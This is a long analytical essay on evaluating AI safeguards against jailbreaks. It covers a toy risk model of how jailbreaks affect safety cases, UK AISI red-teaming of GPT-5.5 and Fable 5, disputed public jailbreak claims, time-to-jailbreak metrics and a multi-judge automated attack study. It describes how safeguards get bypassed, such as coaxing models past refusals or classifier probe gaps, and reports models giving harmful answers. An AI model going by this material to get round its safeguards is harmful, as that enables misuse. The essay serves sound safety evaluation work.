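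| Situation | Days of help in a 200-day attempt | Chance of success | Uplift per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each day of help costs a day of evasion | 100 | 0.50% | $200 million |
| A jailbreak cuts evasion time by a tenth | 105 | 0.55% | $227 million |
| A jailbreak halves evasion time | 133 | 0.89% | $394 million |
| A jailbreak takes 50 hours to find, then always works | 194 | 1.88% | $888 million |
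| No safeguards | 200 | 2.00% | $950 million |

A jailbreak that cuts evasion time by a tenth changes an input to the safety case but not its conclusion, which no longer holds once evasion time falls by about 31%.

The four people who passed all eight levels of Anthropic's public demonstration spent an average of fifty hours on it. If an attacker has to spend that time only once, it takes up about six working days of a 200-day project, so it provides almost no protection. The British government's AI Security Institute needed several hours to find a universal jailbreak in its recent tests, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025). That was about 40 times as long as in earlier tests, but it is still a small part of even a two-week attempt.

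So the safeguards in this model work well only if attackers have to keep finding new jailbreaks, which requires the developer to keep finding and fixing the old ones. Clymer and colleagues assume that the developer retrains its models every 24 hours on jailbreaks that its classifiers caught, that people posted online, or that bounty hunters reported. Someone who found a jailbreak privately, and whose requests the classifiers kept missing, would need only that one. The safety case relies heavily on novices being unable to do this.

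### A jailbreak becomes public

Clymer and colleagues also simulate a complete failure of the safeguards. They define a universal jailbreak more strictly than Anthropic did in its contests, as an automatic or trivially easy way to rewrite any question so that the model answers as it would without safeguards. In each simulated deployment, novices start attempts at random times, and such a jailbreak becomes available to everyone on a chosen date. The researchers then track how the yearly rate of expected harm changes.

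In the run Clymer and colleagues describe, risk levels off below T while the safeguards work. It rises quickly after the jailbreak appears, crosses T three months later and eventually levels off again. The hypothetical developer has committed to correcting dangerous deployments within one month, by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access. They conclude that one month is short enough because the developer can act before risk crosses T.

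But the three months start when the jailbreak appears, while the one month starts when the developer identifies the danger. In this run, risk would therefore cross T if a jailbreak spread for more than two months before the developer noticed it. Risk would also cross T if the developer noticed at once but took more than three months to fix the jailbreak and left access open meanwhile.

The three-month lag also depends on Clymer and colleagues' inputs, which they chose only as an example. With the invented numbers above, the lag is 37 days. An attempt that ends s days after the jailbreak appears gets 200 − s days at half speed and s days at full speed, or 100 + s/2 days of help. The uplift reaches $300 million at about 118 days of help. A developer that needs a month to respond would then have one week to notice the jailbreak.

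The simulation assumes that a jailbroken assistant is as useful as an unguarded one, which is probably pessimistic. In May 2025, Anthropic reported a trial in which 24 people with science or engineering backgrounds, but no biology experience, spent up to 16 hours planning how to obtain an infectious virus. A third had only internet search, a third had an unguarded model, and a third had a guarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. Experts graded the jailbreak group's plans about as highly as the internet search group's, and the unguarded model group's plans significantly higher than both.

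Each group had only eight people, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the jailbreak. Anthropic also cautions against assuming that other jailbreaks degrade the model as much as this one did. Still, the result is a good reason to test how useful a jailbreak is before treating it as a total failure of the safeguards in the risk estimate.

Clymer and colleagues also assume that how fast a user's chance of success grows depends only on the current chance and the assistant. A guarded attacker who has reached 0.5% continues from the point where an unguarded attacker would have 0.5%. This simplifies the calculation but leaves out what the attacker still lacks. Someone who has finished everything except one difficult step might need only one answer, and would then advance much faster than in the simulation. The bottlenecks Anthropic noted in weapons projects are steps of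 this kind, so the assumption may be too optimistic.

The published pseudo-code also contains an error in the other direction. It takes an attacker's chance of success before the jailbreak and adds it to a later figure that already includes it. This double counting makes the simulated risk too high, so correcting the error would lengthen the lag.

### More attackers, and answers they keep

The most doubtful assumption is that a public jailbreak changes neither the number of attempts nor their timing. Someone who never made an attempt because the assistant refused to help might make one after reading about the jailbreak. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the institute's summary of the work, predicts that the number of people trying to evade safeguards will grow during deployment. Most of them may be harmless, but the number of dangerous ones is unlikely to stay exactly the same.

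There is at least a market for unguarded assistants. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) describes a chatbot that its operators advertise to cybercriminals as having no filters. Anyone can find it on Google and choose from five published price tiers. The security firm ThreatDown traced its abilities to rented access to xAI's model Grok. Services like this let people who can't jailbreak a model buy access to one that someone else has jailbroken. However, the report doesn't show how many customers would have attempted the same crimes without the service, and demand for help with cybercrime is weak evidence of demand for help with biological weapons.

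A developer can account for extra attempts by raising a. In the invented example, 40% more attempts would bring the uplift to T even if the safeguards stayed just as strong. Extra attempts prompted by a jailbreak would have a delayed effect, because attackers who start on the day the jailbreak appears still need time to finish.

Suppose the number of new attempts doubles when the jailbreak appears, and the developer fixes it after 30 days. The attackers who started on the first day get 30 days of help at full speed and 170 at half speed, equivalent to 115 days at full speed. Their attempts end more than five months after the fix, and the uplift then reaches an annual rate of about $610 million, twice the threshold. The surge lasts only about a month if attempts return to normal after the fix, so it adds much less to a full year's total. But a developer that checked only whether its fix came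 before day 37 would miss the surge.

A fix also can't take back answers that attackers have already saved. Clymer and colleagues assume that novices make a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from making more, so cutting off access stops their progress. With a universal jailbreak, an attacker could instead ask months' worth of questions in a weekend. If everyone with an attempt under way in the invented example did this during the 30 days, the uplift would cross T on day 37, just as it would without a fix. If nobody did, the uplift would peak at $281 million, just below T.

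Saved answers are less useful than continued access when a project goes wrong in unexpected ways, since a novice can't ask about a failure that hasn't happened yet. The choice of a one-month grace period depends on how much less useful they are. A developer could study this by giving one group of novices a weekend of unguarded access and another group continuous access, then comparing their progress on a harmless project of similar difficulty.

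### When one jailbreak defeats the case

A narrow jailbreak usually just updates an input to the risk estimate. It raises one red-team member's count of answered requests and slightly lowers the estimated effort. Even a universal jailbreak doesn't necessarily defeat the safety case, because expected harm could stay below T on a day when the safeguards block nothing, provided the developer responds in time.

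A narrow jailbreak would still defeat the case if its one answer let a novice cause large-scale harm within days. Clymer and colleagues say their approach is hard to justify when a few requests are enough to cause harm, and they leave fast threats as an open problem. A jailbreak that enabled serious harm along a different pathway would also defeat the case, even if the estimate for the original pathway was correct, because the developer had claimed that no other pathway mattered.

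The developer might also be unable to fix a jailbreak. It could still keep risk below T by restricting access, but only if it were willing to give up the revenue. A fix might also leave many similar weaknesses open. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that one of its authors found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. If that is typical, one public jailbreak suggests that more will follow, and the developer should model a continuing supply of jailbreaks instead of a single event with an end date.

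To refute the case, a critic therefore has to identify the input or assumption that the jailbreak changes and show that a reasonable correction puts the uplift above T. A harmful answer alone is not enough. The critic can do this only if the developer publishes its inputs. A developer that announces that expected harm is acceptably low, but keeps its figures for attempts, damage and lag secret, can answer any jailbreak by saying that its risk estimate already allowed for it. Clymer and colleagues call their risk model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", and a developer could use that uncertainty to hide a great deal.

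Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers rehearse their response to jailbreaks before release. Rehearsals would test the part of the safety case that matters most after a jailbreak, the promise to correct it within one month. A developer could plant a jailbreak without warning its response team and record how long the team took to notice and fix it. If the team took four months, the promise would be false, regardless of what the red team had found.

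### The UK institute's principles

Several researchers at the AI Security Institute worked on the example safety case. The institute had already published a more general procedure, *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, in February 2025. It asks developers to state what their safeguards must achieve, list the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. It also recommends that outside parties gather some of the evidence or assess the developer's evidence. Unlike Clymer and colleagues, the institute doesn't require a figure for expected harm.

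Under these principles, the importance of one jailbreak depends on the requirement the developer wrote at the start. In one of the institute's examples, safeguards must stop people from carrying out malicious cyberattacks with the model's help. If that requirement is taken literally, a narrow jailbreak that enabled one such attack would show that the safeguards had failed. The institute advises developers to specify which attackers they have in mind and what they assume. If a requirement covered only novices with a month to work, a jailbreak that took experts three months to find would not violate it.

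The institute's summary of the principles doesn't distinguish between narrow and universal jailbreaks. It mentions new jailbreaks as a reason to reassess safeguards regularly, but gives no deadline for fixing one and no rule for when a developer should withdraw a model. This makes the principles easy to apply to many kinds of threat, but people can't use them to settle a dispute over a particular jailbreak unless the developer has already said what would count as failure.

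*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers disclose more specific information: how easily people can bypass the safeguards, how well the model performs when they do, and how the developer reassesses its safeguards after new findings. The first two would supply the uplift model's figures for effort and usefulness. The report also says that there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective.

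### Anthropic's one day in five to ten

In its May 2025 safeguards report, which covers a real product, Anthropic rejects the kind of threshold that Clymer and colleagues use. It argues that nobody can base an estimate of catastrophic harm from AI-assisted weapons on real-world statistics. Anthropic's policy required "AI Safety Level 3" protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or use such weapons. The company interpreted this as requiring it to identify the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in them.

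The two approaches also measure added harm against different baselines. Clymer and colleagues compare the guarded assistant with a world in which the developer hasn't released it, where attackers could presumably use rival models. Anthropic's baseline is the tools that attackers had in 2023. This difference has become important because openly downloadable models are now only about four months behind closed ones, according to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, and even the most cautious of them refused less than half of a set of dangerous biology questions. Jailbreaking a closed model that is no better than a downloadable one therefore adds almost no harm against Clymer and colleagues' baseline, but could add a lot against Anthropic's.

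Anthropic was most concerned about "highly effective universal jailbreaks", which work across questions in a domain and preserve most of the model's ability. It treats both properties as matters of degree. Because it expects attackers to need sustained help, it gives narrow jailbreaks less weight, and its safeguards aren't meant to stop people from getting single, widely available facts.

Anthropic rejected a numerical target for harm, but it expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten, or 36 to 73 days a year. It said it could often fix a vulnerability in one to ten days. If each fix took ten days, three to seven public jailbreaks a year would be consistent with the prediction. A single jailbreak that took three months to fix would exceed the predicted limit, and Anthropic acknowledged that fundamental weaknesses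 might take weeks to months to fix.

The first public jailbreak is therefore weak evidence about whether the prediction is true. Testing the prediction requires a record of when each jailbreak appeared, how much of the model's ability it preserved and when the fix took effect. "Publicly known" means that a person can readily find the jailbreak online, so one that circulates in a private group doesn't count. Anthropic considers it unlikely that attackers would find or buy a private one, partly because it expects bounty hunters and others to find the same jailbreak first. Its top bounty at the time was $26,000, less than the $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues allow a novice to spend.

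Even if the prediction is right, the safeguards may provide less protection than it suggests. Access on one day in ten means nine days during a three-month project, and a person can ask dozens of questions in a day. Anthropic acknowledges that attackers might get a useful plan in a short session and carry it out later without the model, though it thinks sustained advice is much more valuable to them.

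Anthropic's evidence that it can fix jailbreaks quickly is a test on about 16,000 prompts from its first contest, split by date. It trained a classifier on variations of attacks from the earlier half. The success rate of attacks in the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%, and making the new classifier took less than an hour. On one set of difficult biology questions, false positives rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. The test is encouraging, but both halves came from the same contest, where people probably kept using similar methods. In its companion report, Anthropic says this technique helps less against attacks unlike those in the training data.

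When Anthropic learns of a change that could materially weaken its argument, the executive responsible for its safety policy must investigate and take "appropriate corrective action" within 30 days. In the report, Anthropic lists stronger classifiers and larger bounties as possible responses but explicitly doesn't commit to any of them. The hypothetical developer in the example safety case has a stricter duty to bring the estimated risk back under control within a month or restrict access.

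Soon after these protections launched, the blog post *Claude 4 You* reported that the AI safety organisation FAR AI had found a simple universal jailbreak in a six-hour test. The fastest successful contestant had needed 33 hours, so the finding should have lowered Anthropic's estimate of the effort required. It would contradict the prediction about public availability only if the method had preserved most of the model's ability and stayed public for weeks. The new classifiers initially covered only biological weapons, so detailed answers about chemical weapons would have shown a gap in what Anthropic chose to protect, but would not have shown that the protections it claimed to have were weak.

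## UK government testers and the claim that no universal jailbreak was found

The UK AI Security Institute attacks leading models with their developers' permission, often before release. In April 2026 it found a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In June it made partial progress toward one for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, just as Anthropic was announcing that a bug bounty had found none.

### GPT-5.5 and its unverified fix

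GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards combine refusal training with a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier picks out content about cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model decides whether to block it. The institute's testers found one method that got forbidden answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them, including when the model worked as an agent, using tools over many turns. According to the system card, the safety report OpenAI published with the model, the method took six hours of expert work to develop.

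The method would pass a test that requires success on every question, like the one in Anthropic's 2025 contests, but OpenAI did not publish the number of requests. If the method succeeded on ten out of ten random requests, the lower bound on its breadth would be 74%, as in those contests. If it succeeded on three out of three, the lower bound would be only 37%.

OpenAI then made several updates to the safeguards and gave the institute a version to retest. A configuration problem in that version kept the institute from verifying that the final safeguards worked before OpenAI published the card.

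OpenAI also wrote that the launch safeguards blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its external red-teaming campaigns. It described those campaigns separately from the institute's testing, so this statement doesn't establish that the institute's jailbreak was blocked. Blocking a known attack shows only that this attack no longer works, and the next attacker will try a variation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guessed in *GPT 5.5* that someone as skilled as the institute's testers would now need "modestly more than six hours". A good fix could add much more time than that, but OpenAI published no measurement showing that its fix did.

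OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the retesting that GPT-5.5 missed. In each round, the institute reported jailbreaks and OpenAI improved the safeguards in response. The institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some let the model complete long agentic tasks, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, without apparent loss of ability. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each reported method before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. These results support Mowshowitz's guess, though they come from a different model.

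The same card shows how effective a fix can look when a developer tests it only against the attack that prompted it. OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of GPU time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, then tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of tasks about reproducing known software vulnerabilities. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the initial safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0%, and after further fixes it solved none. The fixes worked against that jailbreak on these tasks, but the institute was still finding others.

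None of this contradicts what OpenAI claimed. On the page that introduces the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company calls the model's safeguards its "strongest set of safeguards to date" and does not mention the jailbreak. Safeguards that can be broken in six hours can still be stronger than all earlier ones. OpenAI's more important conclusion, that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks, also depends on measures such as account bans and investigations. The jailbreak weakens that conclusion, but nobody can say by how much, because OpenAI had not said how long the safeguards needed to withstand attack.

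### What Anthropic announced about Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it announced that the bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours, and that outside red-teaming organizations had found none "on long-form agentic tasks so far". It added that the institute had "made progress towards one" in a brief initial testing window. A jailbreak counted as universal only if it let a user work with the model "as if its safeguards were not present".

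This definition is demanding. A method does not qualify if it gets the model to answer questions about hacking but fails when the model has to carry out a long attack, because part of the protection is still in place. There is a good argument for a definition this strict, since serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns, as OpenAI reasons in the GPT-5.6 card, and an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each turn must put in rapidly increasing effort.

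Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 defines a universal jailbreak more loosely, as one that unblocks "most or all cyber tasks simultaneously". It also includes the institute's account of its testing. Within a few hours, the testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions on subjects such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they had extended it to agentic work, where the model sometimes completed several steps of a malicious task. They could not yet get it to complete long tasks reliably, but they were working on changes that might achieve this and were still testing when Anthropic released the model.

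"Made progress towards one" is a fair summary of the agentic result, but it leaves out that the testers had already succeeded with single questions. In the same announcement, Anthropic reported that an unnamed partner had found Fable 5 complied with no harmful single-turn cyber requests, with or without any of 30 public jailbreaks. A reader would therefore conclude that Anthropic had solved the problem for single questions. Both results are true, since the partner used public methods and the institute developed its own, but the announcement included only the favorable one.

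CNAS made the opposite omission in its briefing, written while the US order kept Fable 5 offline. It summarized the card as reporting a single-turn jailbreak within hours that the institute extended to agentic workflows "within days", leaving out the word "sometimes" and the failure on complete tasks. It also put the finding directly after the six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5, as evidence that jailbreaks had become easier to find. But the institute had said that the time taken was "not a measure of the relative robustness" of the safeguards and was not directly comparable with its tests of other models, because it had a compressed testing window and had to adapt its methods to long agentic tasks.

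### Where the thousand hours went

Most of the thousand hours were spent attacking an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, behind safeguards similar to Fable 5's. This was the public part of the bounty, which Anthropic estimated at "on the order of 1,000 hours", based on about 100,000 attempts. A smaller private competition tested Fable 5 itself. The card also describes several tests outside the bounty.

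| Tester | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for one task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| UK AISI | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, some multi-step agentic work |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards | Five days adapting an earlier method, about five more on another | A Firefox exploit, several simpler tasks, nothing universal |
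| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | 5% of short tasks completed |

If a private submission took as long as a public attempt, the private bounty amounted to about 20 hours of work on the model Anthropic was releasing. Submissions may well have taken longer, but the total would reach a thousand hours only if they took 50 times as long.

Using Opus 4.8 as a stand-in for Fable 5 is reasonable because the two models had the same classifier. But Anthropic trained a separate probe for each model, using the same data, and the probe decides which conversations the classifier examines. A weakness in Fable 5's probe might therefore never have shown up in the public competition.

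The participants also worked under limits that a real attacker would not have. They had no access through the API (the interface for sending requests to a model from other software), so they could not run highly automated attacks, and they could not rewind a conversation after the safeguards blocked it. The institute combined manual and automated methods, and Anthropic's own automated attacker could rewind. Anthropic lists the participants' limits in the card and says they reduce its confidence in the result, but in the announcement it gave the number of hours without mentioning them.

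The announcement has a similar problem in a chart caption, where Anthropic wrote that on more complex and realistic tasks it had "not yet seen successful jailbreaks on our production system". But Trajectory Labs, a company Anthropic had engaged, had used a jailbreak to exploit a Firefox vulnerability with Opus 4.8, which was standing in for Fable 5 behind Fable 5's safeguards. The caption is true if only Fable 5 counts as the production system, but then Anthropic can't fairly count most of the thousand hours as testing of that system, because they were also spent on the stand-in.

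In the most testable claim, made in the card, Anthropic wrote that its classifiers would probably not be perfect, but that it expected them to "hold up" even if leading experts attacked them continuously for several days. The institute's result contradicts this if holding up includes refusing single questions, since the safeguards against those lasted a few hours. If it means preventing long agentic attacks, the outcome was still open at launch, when those safeguards had lasted more than two days. Anthropic did not say which it meant, so the institute's test could not settle whether the claim was true.

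Anthropic later changed the kind of claim it makes, reporting that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for a successor model, Fable 5.1. Depending on how Anthropic scores severity, this claim could still hold if someone found a universal jailbreak that unlocked nothing very dangerous, but a narrow jailbreak might refute it by unlocking something extremely dangerous.

### What a time-to-jailbreak measures

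At the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. When testers break every model they try, their success can't be used to compare safeguards, so the institute reports the time and effort an expert red-teamer needs to find a universal attack that the model complies with at a high rate. For biological misuse, the time needed rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

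Xander Davies described such a comparison in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), a talk about his team's work at the institute. Finding a jailbreak took about ten minutes for the earlier model and over seven hours for the later one. He said he would have been very happy if someone had told him six months before that a model would last that long. A successful jailbreak can be good news for the developer when the claim is that finding one takes at least a certain time. For example, a jailbreak that took seven hours to find supports a claim of at least five hours, though it would refute a claim of at least ten.

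A 40-fold improvement, from ten minutes to a working day, shows that the developer's work had an effect, but the added time would matter little to a novice with months to spend.

Davies calls time-to-jailbreak "a pretty rough metric". It depends partly on which attacks the testers already know. His team took ten minutes to break the earlier model with a known public attack, while the seven hours for the later model presumably included finding a new one. The seven-hour figure could also become outdated as soon as someone published a method that worked on the later model.

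Luck matters too. Suppose two models are equally hard to break, and that each search succeeds at the same constant rate per hour. The chance that one search takes at least k times as long as the other is then

2 / (k + 1).

For k = 2 this is 67%, so if one model took three hours and another took six, the difference would mean almost nothing. For k = 40 it is about 5%, which makes luck an unlikely explanation for the institute's result. Expert work is probably steadier than the formula assumes, so smaller differences may also be meaningful. But when a developer reports one time from one team, another attempt could have taken much more or less time.

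The figure also depends on the testers' skill, which improves with practice. Davies said that his team developed more sophisticated attacks every time defenders made progress. A model that took the team seven hours in 2025 might take them one hour a year later, even with the same safeguards. This makes models tested at different times harder to compare, and rising times probably understate how much the defenses improved.

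Access can matter even more. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave the institute the exact wording of its policies, the monitor's written reasoning, and immediate feedback on how the classifiers had labeled each message. A real attacker has none of these, so the institute's "within hours" result does not mean that a criminal would need only hours. FAR AI, which tested the same model for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), found no universal jailbreak for less than an estimated $14,000. The extra access is still useful because it lets testers find weaknesses that less informed attackers might take months to reach. Developers should publish what access testers had along with how long they took, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6 but not for the six-hour result on GPT-5.5.

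### Five hours for biology, ten minutes for everything else

The time needed to jailbreak a model can also vary greatly with what the attacker asks for. Davies said his team took about five hours to jailbreak one model on biological misuse, within the narrow set of requests its developer had worked hardest to block. For other harmful requests, jailbreaking the same model took about ten minutes.

Davies attributes the gap to deliberate investment, such as classifiers trained on particular subjects. A model's general capability seems to contribute little. In a competition the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan, more capable models resisted attacks slightly better, but scores on a standard capability test explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance, according to a summary of his talk. A developer that protects one subject well should therefore not expect the protection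 to extend to others.

This is why people who follow the subject get contradictory impressions. A developer can truthfully report that experts needed five hours to break its model's biological safeguards, while someone else posts a screenshot of the same model producing something vile after ten minutes of effort. The screenshot refutes a claim that the model never gives harmful answers, but it is almost no evidence about the biological safeguards, because the request probably did not test them. For the same reason, the five-hour result does not rebut a critic who says the model is easy to misuse in other ways.

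Fable 5's system card contains a similar contrast, in which the harmful answers required no jailbreak. Anthropic sent the model plainly worded harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Through the API, 96.94% of the responses were harmless by Anthropic's grading, so about 3% gave some help with the harm. Instructions that Anthropic adds on its own chat service cut this to about 1.5%. If the failures were spread evenly, someone who sent a hundred such requests through the API would have had a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. The failures probably cluster in certain subjects, which would make them even easier to find for someone who knew where to look. By contrast, the unnamed partner, which tested only cyber requests, got no harmful answers even with 30 public jailbreaks.

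A developer that publishes a time-to-jailbreak should say which requests it covers, and a critic who posts a counterexample should show that the request was one of them. With Fable 5, a critic also has to show which model answered. When the classifiers flag a request, Anthropic usually passes it to an older model, Opus 4.8, and tells the user. An alarming answer about hacking in a Fable 5 conversation may therefore have come from Opus 4.8 after Fable 5's safeguards worked as intended.

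## Screenshots, withheld methods and what counts as a reproducible jailbreak

Shortly after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic and the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator disagreed about, among other things, which model had written some alarming answers. Pliny announced on X that Fable 5 was "liberated". According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny posted several screenshots and said the method had drawn out useful information about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny also posted the model's supposed internal instructions. Anthropic replied that none of this demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems.

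A screenshot shows that some text appeared on someone's screen. It usually omits the rest of the conversation and any failed attempts, and it may not show which model wrote the text. Fable 5's internal instructions were easier to check, because if a second person independently extracted the same text, it would almost certainly be genuine. But that would show only that the model can be made to reveal its instructions, not that it can be made to help with a cyberattack.

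### Anthropic's replies

Anthropic said that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs. This is plausible, since Fable 5 hands flagged requests to Opus 4.8. If so, those outputs aren't evidence that Fable 5 was jailbroken. Anthropic's logs would show which model produced them, but outsiders can't read the logs, and SecurityWeek's account doesn't identify the disputed outputs. Pliny could have helped by posting whole conversations, because Anthropic usually tells users when it switches models.

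Anthropic also said that the outputs that did come from Fable 5 contained only general information from public sources and gave no meaningful uplift. Outsiders can check this more easily, by searching for the same information. Public availability affects how much the failure matters, but a model that refuses to explain something and then explains it has still failed to refuse.

Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak would have to bypass its core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities, such as developing bioweapons or carrying out sophisticated cyberattacks. This limit predates Pliny's claim. Anthropic had said in 2025 that its safeguards weren't meant to stop people from getting single, widely available facts, and its launch claim for Fable 5 was about universal jailbreaks. But the definition is narrower than the usual one, and narrower than the wording Anthropic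 used a few weeks later, when it described jailbreaks as "unusual ways of prompting an AI model to bypass its safeguards". By that wording, Pliny may well have found a jailbreak, though not a serious one, so Anthropic's denial would have been easier to defend if it had covered only serious jailbreaks.

The reply about classifiers is harder to assess. Anthropic said that Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing despite its refusals, a familiar weakness of nearly all language models, and that this had not disabled the separate classifiers. That distinction also predates Pliny's post. But if an answer from Fable 5 reached Pliny, the classifiers either weren't meant to block it or missed it. They probably weren't meant to block answers about explosives and psychological manipulation. They were meant to block at least some answers about cybersecurity and chemistry, so Anthropic needed to explain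 which ones. It didn't publish a detailed list of the cyber harms its classifiers are and aren't designed to prevent until it put Fable 5 back online.

Anthropic said that a wider review of recent usage had found no evidence of anyone getting past the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content. Nobody outside the company can repeat that review, and its value depends on how well it found successful attacks. If there were three such attacks and the review had a 50% chance of catching each one, it would miss all three about one time in eight. It would do worse if it relied on classifiers similar to those the attackers had already fooled.

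The security expert Bruce Schneier nevertheless treated the matter as settled. In *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), he wrote that the guardrails were meant to ensure that nobody could use Fable 5 to create cyberattacks, and that this restriction "was bypassed within days". But Anthropic had not promised to stop every jailbreak, and a screenshot of information about cybersecurity doesn't show that anyone used the model to create a cyberattack. Schneier's two-sentence post doesn't address Anthropic's replies.

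One of Schneier's readers, Matthias Urlichs, took the post to be about Pliny and thought the jailbreak didn't mean much, because the vast majority of users couldn't do what Pliny did. The objection is reasonable, but only while the method stays with a few experts.

### Announcing a jailbreak without the method

In July 2026 Pliny announced a universal jailbreak for all leading models but withheld the method. This kept the method away from people who would misuse it, but outsiders had no procedure to repeat and had to rely on Pliny's reputation.

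That reputation is some evidence, since Pliny has a long record of jailbreaking new models. But it is stronger evidence that Pliny can jailbreak each of these models than that one method works on all of them. Someone with a different narrow jailbreak for each model could produce the same screenshots.

An outsider could test the broader claim without publishing the method. Suppose a tester picks three new requests for each of five models and gives the finder an hour to get all fifteen answered. If the finder succeeds, the method works on at least 82% of such combinations, by the same calculation that gave 74% for ten out of ten. The deadline is short because someone with a collection of narrow jailbreaks would need time to adapt them. The tester would also need to see the full conversations or have the developers confirm which models had answered, so at least one other party would have to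 be trusted with confidential information.

0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* makes a more modest claim of the same type. 0DIN runs a bug bounty for AI models and says it had 11 working bypasses of Anthropic's new model on its first day. For context, it reports a fall from 130 to 91 to 11 over successive Anthropic releases. But people had tested the newest model for only a small part of its intended lifespan, so the fall probably exaggerates the improvement. The count also doesn't measure severity. One jailbreak in 0DIN's public records (2026), which affected three older Claude models, is rated "low" in severity, and eleven bypasses like that would be much less worrying than one that helped with a real attack.

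### A jailbreak that Anthropic had marked "resolved"

In December 2026 a researcher complained that a jailbreak still worked after Anthropic had marked it "resolved". According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a report on a Greek technology site, he and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute had found seven ways to jailbreak language models, two of which worked on Claude, and he had told Anthropic about them. A few days before Anthropic's stock market listing, he retried one, which he calls Inception, and found that exactly the same prompts still worked. He says Anthropic did not answer his reports.

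The site traces the jailbreaks to *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, a July article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* by the researcher David Kuszmar (2026). Kuszmar reported that his exploits worked on nearly all major language models, and called for slower deployment and more transparency.

Inception is much older than the article. A jailbreak of that name appears in CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), a public vulnerability notice published that April, which lists Claude among the affected services. If this is the same jailbreak, it had been on public record for about a year and a half when Kuszmar tried it again. Because of the notice, readers don't have to take his word that the jailbreak exists, but his December result still rests on his own account.

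That result contradicts Anthropic if "resolved" meant that it had blocked these prompts on all its current models, since one success on one of those models is enough to refute that claim, but not if it meant only that Anthropic had closed the report. Anthropic could also have fixed the model it had at the time and then lost the fix in a later one. This would be an easy mistake to make, but someone who reports a jailbreak and reads "resolved" would reasonably expect the fix to last.

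Kuszmar says that even the most basic blacklist would have blocked the prompts. He is probably right about those exact prompts, but a blacklist would do little against anyone willing to reword them. His result is therefore weak evidence about how hard Claude is to jailbreak. It is better evidence that Anthropic wasn't retesting old reports on new models, which takes little effort and would have caught the problem.

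Malinor's *Cross-Model Context Inheritance in Anthropic's Claude* similarly complains that Anthropic gave no substantive answer in 94 days to a report of a supposed universal jailbreak. The disclosure includes the correspondence but lets only institutions check the technical details, so readers can judge whether Anthropic was slow to respond but not whether the jailbreak works. A company can ignore a worthless report too, so the lack of a substantive answer isn't evidence that the jailbreak works.

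### Five judges and 7,826 harmful requests

An automated study avoids some of the problems with screenshots because it uses a fixed list of requests and counts the failures. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and later Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, ranging from fraud to child safety. Another AI model ran the attacks without a human expert. An automatic scorer flagged answers that looked harmful, and five judge models from different companies then assessed them. An answer counted as a jailbreak only if at least four of the five classified it as harmful.

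Franco had previously used three judges, but one of them approved 99–100% of the answers it was given, so the decision in effect came down to a single vote. The new panel is much stricter than the first scorer. For one type of attack on Opus 4.8, it confirmed only 15.5% of the flagged answers, so the scorer alone would have reported more than six times as many jailbreaks.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
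|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, all attacks | 1,315 | 620 | 1,282 |
| Harmful answers, two attacks used on all three models | 902 | 426 | 1,282 |
| Share of those attempts, at least four judges agreeing | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Share if one judge is enough | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| Share if all five must agree | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |
| Share of those attempts that got any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |

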